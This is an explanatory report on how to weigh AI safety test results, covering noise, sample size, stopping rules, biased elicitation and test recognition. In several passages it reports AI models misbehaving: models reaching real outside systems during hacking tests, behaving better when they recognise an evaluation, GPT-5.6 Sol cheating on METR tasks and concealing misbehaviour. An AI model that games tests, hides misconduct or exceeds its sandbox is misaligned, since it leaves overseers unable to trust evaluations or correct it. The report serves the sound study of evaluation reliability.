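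Making these tests safer can make them less informative. Anthropic had turned off the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Internet access makes a test more realistic, so properly isolating the test environment reduces the danger but may make the test less realistic. Careful monitoring has less effect on what the test measures, though it adds to the cost.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, widened its search to about 481 million records, and agreed to an investigation by METR that would last at least eight weeks. A budget that covered only staff and computing would have left out these further costs.

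In the running example, suppose Test A had a 1% chance of causing damage of 100. The expected harm would be 1, which would reduce the test's net value from 4.1 to 3.1 before other costs. Since much of that damage would fall on outsiders, a developer that counted only its own losses would subtract less than 1.

### The inputs are guesses

The main weakness of these calculations is that nobody knows the inputs. There is no long record of dangerous models from which to estimate the 10%, and the −200 stands for harms that may never have happened before. The table below shows how the value of Test A changes with both guesses, along with the developer's best choice without a test. The benefit of releasing a safe model stays at 10.

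| Chance of danger | Harm of 100 | Harm of 200 | Harm of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (release) | 0.61 (release) | 2.21 (release) |
| 5% | 3.05 (release) | 6.55 (hold) | 4.55 (hold) |
| 10% | 6.10 (hold) | 4.10 (hold) | 0.10 (hold) |
| 20% | 3.20 (hold) | 0 (hold) | 0 (hold) |

The value of the same test ranges from 0 to 6.55. It is highest when the developer is close to undecided, because a result can then easily change the decision, and falls towards zero when the developer is already confident either way. With a harm of 200, two people who put the chance of danger at 5% and 20% would disagree about whether Test A was worth running, even if they agreed about its accuracy.

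Higher stakes can make a test less valuable. If the chance of danger is 10%, doubling the harm from 200 to 400 removes nearly all of Test A's value, because the harm from dangerous models it misses becomes too large for a pass to justify release. For harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework defines as severe, a test must be much more accurate. If releasing a safe model brought $1 billion in benefits and releasing a dangerous one cost $200 billion, release would make sense only when the chance of danger was below 0.5%. Starting from a 10% chance, a test with 90% specificity would need a sensitivity of about 96% to have any value.

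The best action depends less on the guesses than the value of the result does. With a harm of 200, releasing after a pass on Test A and holding after a fail is the right policy for any starting chance of danger between 0.6% and 18.4%. For Test B, the range is 1.0% to 8.3%. A developer can therefore work out how wrong its guess would have to be to change the best action, which is often easier than settling on one number. The choice also stays the same if the 10% is an average of very different estimates. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that when payoffs are linear in the uncertain quantity, as they are here, only its average affects the choice.

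Raiffa and Schlaifer also defend the use of guesses in general. They argue that someone who refuses to write down a probability and a loss still has to decide, and that a decision made this way is essentially arbitrary. They complain that statisticians treat conventional cut-offs such as 0.05 with "superstitious awe" while paying little attention to consequences. A preset pass mark in a safety framework carries a similar risk, since it implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody has stated one. But writing the numbers down doesn't make them accurate, and a developer that wants to release a model can choose guesses that favour release.

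The accuracy of a test is often a guess too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current methods don't reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave. Evaluators can rarely check their error rates against models already known to be dangerous. The value of Test A falls from 4.1 to 2.1 if its true sensitivity is 70%, and to 0.1 if it is 60%. If the true figure is 50%, the developer in effect has Test B but believes it has Test A. It would then release the model after a pass and lose 1.9 on average, whereas holding the model without any test would give 0.

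## How much does random error cost, and how much testing is enough?

Random error matters most when a result is close to the pass mark, because a few more runs could reverse the decision. It has almost no effect when the result is far from the mark. The number of runs needed therefore depends on the test. A few dozen runs can be enough to tell whether a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks or hardly any of them, while thousands may be too few to rule out a rare but dangerous failure.

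### Where noise comes from

Part of the noise comes from the choice of test items. If an evaluator uses 20 hacking tasks, a different 20 would have been a little easier or harder for the model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. Adding new tasks reduces it, but rerunning the same 20 doesn't.

The model's output also varies, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. It can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, which Wang calls prediction noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this noise with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each setup ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs still differed with the deliberate randomness turned off, because small differences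 in computation remained. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions.

An average score can therefore understate what a persistent user could get from a model. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. A safeguard has to hold every time, because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success.

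Noise can also hide real differences between systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents one machine-learning task and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Results from identical runs of one pairing varied more than the six pairings' averages did. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Both studies measured coding ability in open-weight models, not dangerous abilities. But tests of hacking or sabotage also use agents that work through many steps, so their results probably vary in a similar way.

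Graders add noise when a person or an AI judge would score the same work differently a second time. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, grader noise mattered less than the agent's own inconsistency. Over five repeats of one setup, about 60% of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent's work passed a formal check. Half of the 32 test points passed on some runs and failed on others. A test without a formal check may depend much more on its graders, and human raters disagree even about agents already in use.

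### The margin of error

If a model completes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Researchers often call this share the pass rate, even when a high rate counts against release. The measured pass rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 tasks and 4 points with 164 questions, the size of a well-known coding benchmark that Wang uses as an example.

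Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that follows this pattern, with about 9 runs of the benchmark needed to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

New tasks usually help more than repeats. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing each task in the easier half of a large pool, and a 20% chance for each task in the harder half. An evaluator who draws tasks at random from the pool would get these standard errors:

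- 20 tasks with one attempt each: 11.2 points
- 20 tasks with ten attempts each: 7.3 points
- 200 tasks with one attempt each: 3.5 points

The last two options both use 200 attempts. However many times the evaluator repeats the 20 tasks, the error never falls below 6.7 points.

Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because both models face the same easy and hard items. In Wang's example with 164 questions, a simple comparison can't rule out chance unless the models differ by about 11 points. Matching their results question by question and averaging over repeated attempts cuts that to 2 to 4 points. This matters when a developer uses quick tests to support reusing the results of slower tests from an early checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5. If the quick tests could miss a 10-point gap, finding no difference is weak evidence that the slower tests' results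 still apply.

### What a clean record proves

The standard error formula fails when a model never does the dangerous thing in testing. It gives an error of zero even after only a few runs, which are too few to show that the true rate is zero.

A better method is to find the highest true failure rate at which a clean record would still be unsurprising. If the model fails dangerously at a rate r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

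A rate of 1% sounds low, but at a million uses a day it would mean 10,000 failures a day:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. They also assume that every use resembles a test run. If only one use in 1,000 gives the model a chance to fail this way, the 10,000 becomes 10. The runs must be independent too. Repeating 30 prompts ten times each gives less assurance than running 300 different prompts, because the model may behave the same way each time it gets the same prompt.

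A small test can easily miss a rare problem. Claude models entered real outside systems in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. GPT-6 Astra never went after a decoy in OpenAI's test, but if OpenAI had run that test only 30 times, the true rate could still have been as high as 10%.

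Grading errors are especially troublesome when a model's true failure rate is near zero. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail about 1% of the time. These errors occur at random, but each one raises the measured failure rate, so more runs cannot remove the bias.

### What noise costs in the running example

The developer in the earlier example gains 10 from releasing a safe model, loses 200 from releasing a dangerous one, and starts with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. In this version, the test is a set of hacking tasks, of which a dangerous model completes 50% and a safe one 20%. The test's only flaw is noise, so with unlimited tasks it would always separate the two kinds of model and be worth 9, the value of perfect information.

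The table shows the best pass mark for each number of tasks. The last column assumes that each task costs 0.05 to run.

| Tasks | Pass if the model completes at most | Misses | False alarms | Value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 18.8% | 26.3% | 2.89 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 2 | 5.5% | 32.2% | 5.01 | 4.51 |
| 20 | 6 | 5.8% | 8.7% | 7.07 | 6.07 |
| 40 | 12 | 0.8% | 4.3% | 8.44 | 6.44 |
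| 80 | 26 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 8.95 | 4.95 |

Noise removes about two thirds of the test's potential value with five tasks and about 6% with 40. Going from 40 tasks to 80 adds 0.51 to the value but costs another 2, so the developer should stop well before 80. A cheaper test or a more valuable model would justify using more tasks.

The averages in the table combine very different individual results. Suppose the developer has run 20 tasks and the model completed 6. The chance that it is dangerous is then 3.6%, which is below the 4.8% breakeven point, so the developer should release it. If it had completed 7 of the 20, that chance would be 13% and the developer should not release it. With 6 completed, running ten more tasks is worth 4.8. With 2 completed, it would be worth less than 0.001. With 12 completed, it would be worth nothing, because release would not be justified even if the model failed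 all ten.

Real models vary by degree rather than falling into two kinds. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 20% of a type of task, and an evaluator runs 100 of those tasks. A model with a true rate of 10% would reach 20% by chance in about one of every 500 evaluations. A model with a true rate of 18% would reach it about a third of the time, and about one time in six even with 400 tasks.

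How much such a mistake matters depends on what the threshold represents. If risk rises gradually with ability, a model at 18% is almost as dangerous as one at 22%, so putting it on the wrong side makes little difference. If risk jumps at the threshold, for example because attacks begin to work without human help, an error of a few points can have serious consequences.

### Stopping early

Some results are clear long before others, so a fixed number of runs wastes effort on the easy cases. In August 2026 AISI published optstop, a program that determines during an evaluation whether to continue. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the main rule, which is to stop when the credible interval is narrower than a set width. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and the starting assumptions. The default probability is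 97%, and Pilditch set the width to 5 percentage points.

Optstop applies the rule both to repeated attempts at one task and to a whole group of tasks. It can therefore stop repeating a task that the model always fails while continuing with one where the outcome varies. It also stops if the interval is no longer shrinking, since more runs would add little.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting ran to its full length of about 2,000 trials while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The savings averaged 73% for tests with right-or-wrong answers and 95% for tests with continuous scores, because a continuous score carries more information per trial.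 An outside evaluator with only a few days of access could use the time saved for parts of the assessment it would otherwise drop.

The basic rule is risky when a model's success rate is close to zero. A long string of failures quickly narrows the interval, so testing could stop before a rare success occurs. In a test for dangerous abilities, that success may be the most important thing to find. A model that writes a working attack in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts.

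When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, which forces the test to continue. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, as the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the program stopped after 120 trials and estimated a rate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the program ran 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. At that true rate, the chance of seeing no successes is 46% in 120 independent trials and 0.3% in 910.

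In that simulation, however, the safeguard applied to any rate below 10%, while the published default is 1%. With the default, an early estimate of 2.7% would be too high to trigger the safeguard, if the program uses that estimate to decide. An evaluator looking for rare dangerous successes should probably raise the threshold.

A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In another simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An interval 5 points wide is also too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. At a million uses a day, that is a difference of 9,000 failures a day.

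Optstop is designed to produce a precise score, which is useful when an institute reports to many readers with different pass marks. A developer with one decision to make could often stop testing sooner. If the pass mark is 20% and the model has completed 35 of the first 40 tasks, the developer doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 85% or 90%.

### Looking until the model passes

Stopping early becomes dangerous when the tester stops because the result is favourable. Suppose the developer in the example uses the 20-task test, which a dangerous model passes 5.8% of the time. If the model fails, the developer tests it again with 20 new tasks, and releases it the first time it passes. The chance that a dangerous model is released rises to 16% with up to three attempts and 26% with up to five.

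The value of testing falls from 7.07 with one attempt to 5.73 with up to three and 3.86 with up to five, even before counting the cost of the extra tasks. It falls because the developer ignores the earlier failures. If the developer ran all 100 tasks and judged them together, the test would be worth almost 9.

The same thing happens more subtly when a tester keeps adding to one set of results and checks after every run whether they have reached a conventional significance level. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tester who checks continuously will eventually get a false positive. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a lower bound on how fast the risk grows. If each check has at least a 5% chance of a false pass, regardless of earlier results, the total chance is at least 39% after ten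 checks and at least 63% after 20.

Bayesian methods are often considered immune to this problem because their estimates depend on the data and the starting assumptions but not on the reason for stopping. Pilditch relies on this principle for optstop's decisions about groups of tasks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, cautions that Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, are immune only under specific conditions.

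Always-valid tests keep their error guarantee no matter how often the tester checks the results. The same review explains the idea through gambling. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. The odds are fair if the hypothesis is true, so the tester can't expect to make money from a dangerous model. If the model is dangerous, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20, regardless of when the tester looks or stops. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

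In the example, a dangerous model fails a task 50% of the time and a safe one fails 80% of the time. The tester can multiply the total by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each time the model fails a task, and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 each time it completes one. If the developer releases the model only when the total reaches 20, a dangerous model has at most a 5% chance of ever being released. Seven failures in a row are enough for release, and a safe model needs about 16 or 17 tasks on average. A dangerous model might never reach 20, so the developer also needs to set a point at which to stop testing and hold the model back.

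Zhou and colleagues apply the method to a harder problem, in which an auditor searches for any type of input that the model handles badly and chooses each case based on the last. In one test, a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and in some experiments about 20 observations were enough to show that a model had a failure.

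Weaknesses just below the acceptable level took much longer to confirm, for the same reason that noise matters most near a pass mark. Zhou and colleagues prove that this kind of audit can fail a model early but cannot reliably pass it before the auditor has used up a preset budget. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor did not find a problem. In their experiments, models with real weaknesses often passed when the auditor's search strategy was poor.

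Cho and Sun use an e-process to decide when an AI system should hand over a program it has written, which is a smaller decision than releasing a model. On 30 tasks that the system never solved, a rule based on the model's confidence handed over a wrong program 23 times, and a rule based on stable scores did so 7 times. The e-process, set to a 10% error limit, handed over none. By the rule of three, zero out of 30 is compatible with a true error rate of about 10%, so the experiment alone doesn't show that the method's error rate is below its limit. The guarantee also depends on earlier failures having looked at least as convincing as new ones will.

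The protection slows release. On the 148 tasks that the system solved at some point, the e-process released a program 77% of the time, after an average of 6.3 attempts, compared with 2 to 2.5 for the two simpler rules.

### Choosing the pass mark and the amount of testing together

Fixing the error rate by convention and then choosing a sample size to match, as many fields do, works badly in the running example. If the developer insisted on a miss rate below 2.5% with ten tasks, it would have to fail any model that completed more than one task. It would hold back 62% of safe models, and the test would be worth 3.17 instead of 5.01. With 80 tasks, a developer that accepted the full 2.5% miss rate would let through more dangerous models than it needed to, and the test would be worth 8.67 instead of 8.95.

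Drug regulators face the same choice. By convention, a trial should have at most a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what the limit would be if it reflected the harm from each kind of mistake. Their expected cost has two parts:

- If the drug doesn't work, the cost is the chance of approving it times the harm from its side effects, plus the harm to patients who take it during the trial.
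- If the drug works, the cost is the chance of rejecting it times the harm from leaving the disease untreated, plus the harm from delaying the drug while the trial runs.

They weighted each part by its probability, which they assumed to be 50%, and found the sample size and pass mark that minimized the total. They estimated the harms from US data on deaths and disability. On their scale from 0 to 1, pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment.

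| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving a drug that doesn't work | 27.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Chance of approving a drug that works | 98.8% | 98.2% | about 80% |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 | varies |

For pancreatic cancer, the best trial is smaller and much more lenient than usual, because taking a useless drug harms patients far less than waiting for a good one. For prostate cancer, it is larger and stricter than usual. The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal false-positive rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

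The same method applies to AI, where a miss corresponds to approving a useless drug with side effects and a false alarm corresponds to rejecting a good drug. A developer can choose the number of tasks and the pass mark together, account for losses from delay, and set different limits for different dangers. The limit on misses should be far lower for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons than for a test of whether it gives rude replies.

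The calculation also works in reverse, from a chosen standard to the assumptions that would justify it. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that a standard trial with a 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of approving a working drug would be the best choice for a mild disease with about 17,500 patients. An outsider can do the same with an AI developer's pass mark. In the 20-task test, allowing up to six completed tasks is best if the harm from a dangerous release is between about 66 and 266, and allowing only five is best if it is between about 266 and 1,060. These ranges are wide, so the developer can choose a reasonable pass mark without a precise estimate of the harm, but a regulator could still ask whether the implied figure is plausible.

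The 27.9% limit does not apply to AI. It is so high because patients with pancreatic cancer would benefit from a good drug and bear the side effects of a bad one, and they can decline to take it. Someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Users' desperation can't justify a lenient limit when other people bear much of the harm. Harm in the drug model also grows in proportion to the number of users, whereas one person with a dangerous AI model could hurt thousands.

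The inputs are also harder to estimate for AI than for drugs, where regulators have records of deaths, disability and side effects. Even in medicine, the best limit depends heavily on the initial probability that the drug works. For a pancreatic cancer drug, raising that probability from 50% to 60% raises the best limit from 27.9% to 51.2%.

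## What is a result worth when the test is systematically wrong?

Acting on a biased test can be worse than having no test, and running it more often can add to the damage. Suppose a model can complete 50% of a type of hacking task, but the evaluator's setup gets it to complete only 30%. With 20 tasks, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so a result of 30% is still consistent with the true rate. With 2,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to 2 points, and the evaluator becomes almost certain of the wrong number. A hundred times as much testing reduces the typical error only from 22 points to 20.

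The effect on decisions is larger. In the hacking test from the running example, a dangerous model completes 50% of tasks and a safe one 20%. Suppose poor elicitation lowers those figures to 30% and 12%. The table shows what the developer gains or loses on average by relying on the test instead of holding the model.

| | 20 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 7.07 | 8.95 |
| Bias the developer doesn't know about | −3.2 | −5.6 |
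| Bias the developer knows and corrects for | 4.9 | 8.4 |

A developer that doesn't know about the bias keeps the old pass marks, and so releases 61% of dangerous models after 20 tasks and 73% after 80. The longer test does more harm because it reduces the noise that was pushing some dangerous models over the pass mark and so blocking their release. A developer that knows the size of the bias can lower the pass mark to 3 tasks out of 20, or 15 out of 80, which recovers most of the lost value and makes more testing helpful again.

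### Tests that share their errors

Test A misses 20% of dangerous models. A developer might try to reduce that rate by running the test twice and releasing a model only if it passes both times. This helps only if the second run catches some of the dangerous models that the first missed. To isolate the effect of misses, assume that a safe model gets the same result both times.

| | One run | Two runs, independent misses | Two runs that always miss together |
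|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Chance of danger after passing | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Value | 4.1 | 7.3 | 4.1 |

The second run adds 3.2 if the misses are independent and nothing if they always coincide. If half the misses come from a flaw that affects every run, two runs are worth 5.9 and ten runs are worth only 6.1.

A second run can even reduce the value, to 3.3 if both runs miss the same dangerous models but their false alarms are independent. Requiring a model to pass both runs then holds back 19% of safe models instead of 10% and catches no more dangerous ones.

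Treating shared misses as independent does more harm when the stakes are higher. If a dangerous release caused a loss of 1,000, the developer should release only when the chance of danger is below about 1%. After two passes, it would put the chance at 0.5%, release the model, and expect an average gain of 4.1. If the misses coincided, it would instead lose 11.9 on average.

A mediocre test with different flaws, such as Test B in the earlier example, can therefore be worth more than another run of a good test.

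Tests can share errors because they use the same prompts, grader or software. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 also shared a reliance on the model being tested, because the company used it extensively to debug the evaluation software and analyse results under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use that role to influence many results at once, though it did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

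### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with another. The effort setting also affects the score. Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at its lowest setting and 65.4% at its highest. Rerunning either model only in its weaker setup would not have revealed the difference.

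The gap can be much wider on tests of dangerous abilities. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 achieved more than twice as much with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. With the experimental scaffold, it made a program run 427 times as fast, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the evaluation. Anthropic associates a 300-fold speedup, well below that result, with about 40 hours of expert work.

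Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher, a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. The model had passed most of the preset marks on short tasks, so those tasks could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolds, though some thought a sufficiently powerful scaffold might already make it possible. The survey probably doesn't share the benchmarks' flaws, but 16 employees are a small sample, and they have a stake in the result.

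Good elicitation takes longer than collecting the runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that about 1,000 test runs should take roughly a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to learn how the model behaves, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, and then check for cheating. An evaluator with three days may therefore complete enough runs to keep noise low but have no time to reduce bias.

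### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave models harmful requests designed to get around refusals and measured how often they responded safely. When the researchers told the models that they were undergoing a safety evaluation and gave them the details, the rate of safe responses rose from 55% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 3% to 78% for Mistral Large.

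Those figures show how large the effect can be, but an evaluator wouldn't normally announce the test. Recognition also doesn't always change behaviour. With hints and a record of earlier tests in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 said it might be in a test in 92% of cases but responded safely in only 7%, compared with 1% at baseline. The OpenAI models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in the test than in comparable real use. Evaluators therefore can't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer, and they can't correct for it by a fixed amount.

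The worst case is a model that behaves well in tests in order to be released. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work through a case with 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real uses. The developer starts with a 50% chance that the model is misaligned, and releases it only if it never misbehaves in testing. What a clean record proves depends on the model:

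- If a misaligned model misbehaves 1% of the time regardless of circumstances, a clean record cuts the chance that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.
- If it can't tell tests from real use and misbehaves at the rate that serves its aims best, it has a 37% chance of passing. A clean record then cuts the chance of misalignment only to about 27%.
- If it can always tell them apart, it passes every time and the chance stays at 50%.

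A model that only sometimes recognises real use falls between the last two cases. It may also pass every test, and then adding tests achieves nothing. These cases are deliberately simple models, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading them as descriptions of real systems. But they show that 1,000 clean runs can be anything from near-proof to no evidence, depending on something the runs don't measure.

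Apollo Research faced this problem with Opus 4.6. In preliminary testing, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and it endorsed a statement that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

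If a misaligned model that recognises the tests would produce the same clean result as an aligned one, the result can't change the estimated chance of danger, so it is worth nothing. Publishing it as a pass could be worse than publishing nothing, since some readers would act on it.

AISI did report its findings on the same model, but also measured how well the model could recognise a test. The table gives the results Anthropic published from AISI's three days of testing.

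| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out which of two conversations is a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was less likely than its predecessors to mention unprompted that it was being tested, but it was better at recognising tests when asked. Anthropic's own tests gave similar results. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that test recognition was becoming less of a problem.

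The same ambiguity came up with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Apollo found that Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. OpenAI cautioned in its system card that Sol might be less aware of tests, or might be aware and not say so.

### Cheating, and the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol gave METR a more immediate problem. METR ran the model on its standard set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

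| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each way of scoring cheating runs has its own bias. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task without cheating, which may be wrong. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out those runs removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

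More runs could have narrowed each interval, but they would not have shown which treatment of the cheating runs was right. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as METR earlier estimated, that gap equals about a year and a half of AI progress. Seven months earlier, reclassifying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating runs had changed its estimate by little more than an hour.

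Some decisions would be the same anywhere in this range. If a framework required extra safeguards for models that could complete four-hour tasks, Sol would need them under all three estimates, because even the lowest interval starts at five hours. If the threshold were 40 hours, a full working week, METR's usual method would put Sol below it and the other two methods would put it above. An estimate of 11.3 hours would make Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, which had been public since February, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of any publicly known model, and a careful developer would have reason to stop and investigate before release.

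On the most serious question, METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is sensible, but the check was only partly independent, because OpenAI supplied the scores and a model that cheats on one set of automatically marked tasks may also cheat on others.

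METR learned more from the evaluation about Sol's behaviour than about its ability. The high rate of cheating is informative whichever time horizon is correct, though METR notes that the rate also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. METR and OpenAI also saw the model conceal misbehaviour. OpenAI had Sol redo real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. In about one in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. That rate was higher than GPT-5.5's, and OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol on long coding tasks. A company deciding how much access to give Sol could use these results without knowing its time horizon.

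METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems, which suggested that it would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. But METR added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because training could have taught that model to avoid detection. On this view, a result showing fewer problems on the same tests could be more worrying, unless evaluators had another way to tell good behaviour from concealment.

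### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can show the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. When Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability. It was therefore unclear whether the apparent jump from earlier models was real.

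When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, the model reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR put its time horizon at no less than 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. The result still supported some decisions because it was strong evidence that Mythos could do tasks of several hours, but it could not show that the model would fail at week-long tasks.

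Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic said it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in hacking. If every new model gets top marks, whether or not it is dangerous, the result can't change any decision, so the test is worth nothing.

Harder tasks restore the value of test results for a while. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, using a new test suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete work that takes a person about a week. METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, where models have more room to improve. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the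 designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). These tasks are slower and more expensive to run because people have to score them.

### When a biased result is still useful

A test that understates a model's ability still gives a lower bound on that ability. If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating or having seen the answer, it can do that task, however poor the elicitation was. Kovařík and colleagues point out that this holds even for a model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, since it can't display an ability it lacks.

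Whether a lower bound is worth anything depends on what the developer would do without the test. Suppose the chance of danger in the running example were 2% instead of 10%, so that without a test the developer would release the model. The biased 20-task test would still catch 39% of dangerous models and raise almost no false alarms. Even if the developer didn't know about the bias, the test would be worth 1.5, about half the value of the unbiased test with the same pass mark. A developer that would otherwise hold the model needs a pass it can trust, which a lower bound can't provide.

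Bias matters less in comparisons if it affects every model equally. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in METR's estimates of how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A regulator could therefore rely on the trend more than on any one model's time horizon. However, METR may have recruited more skilled people for harder tasks, which could distort the trend too.

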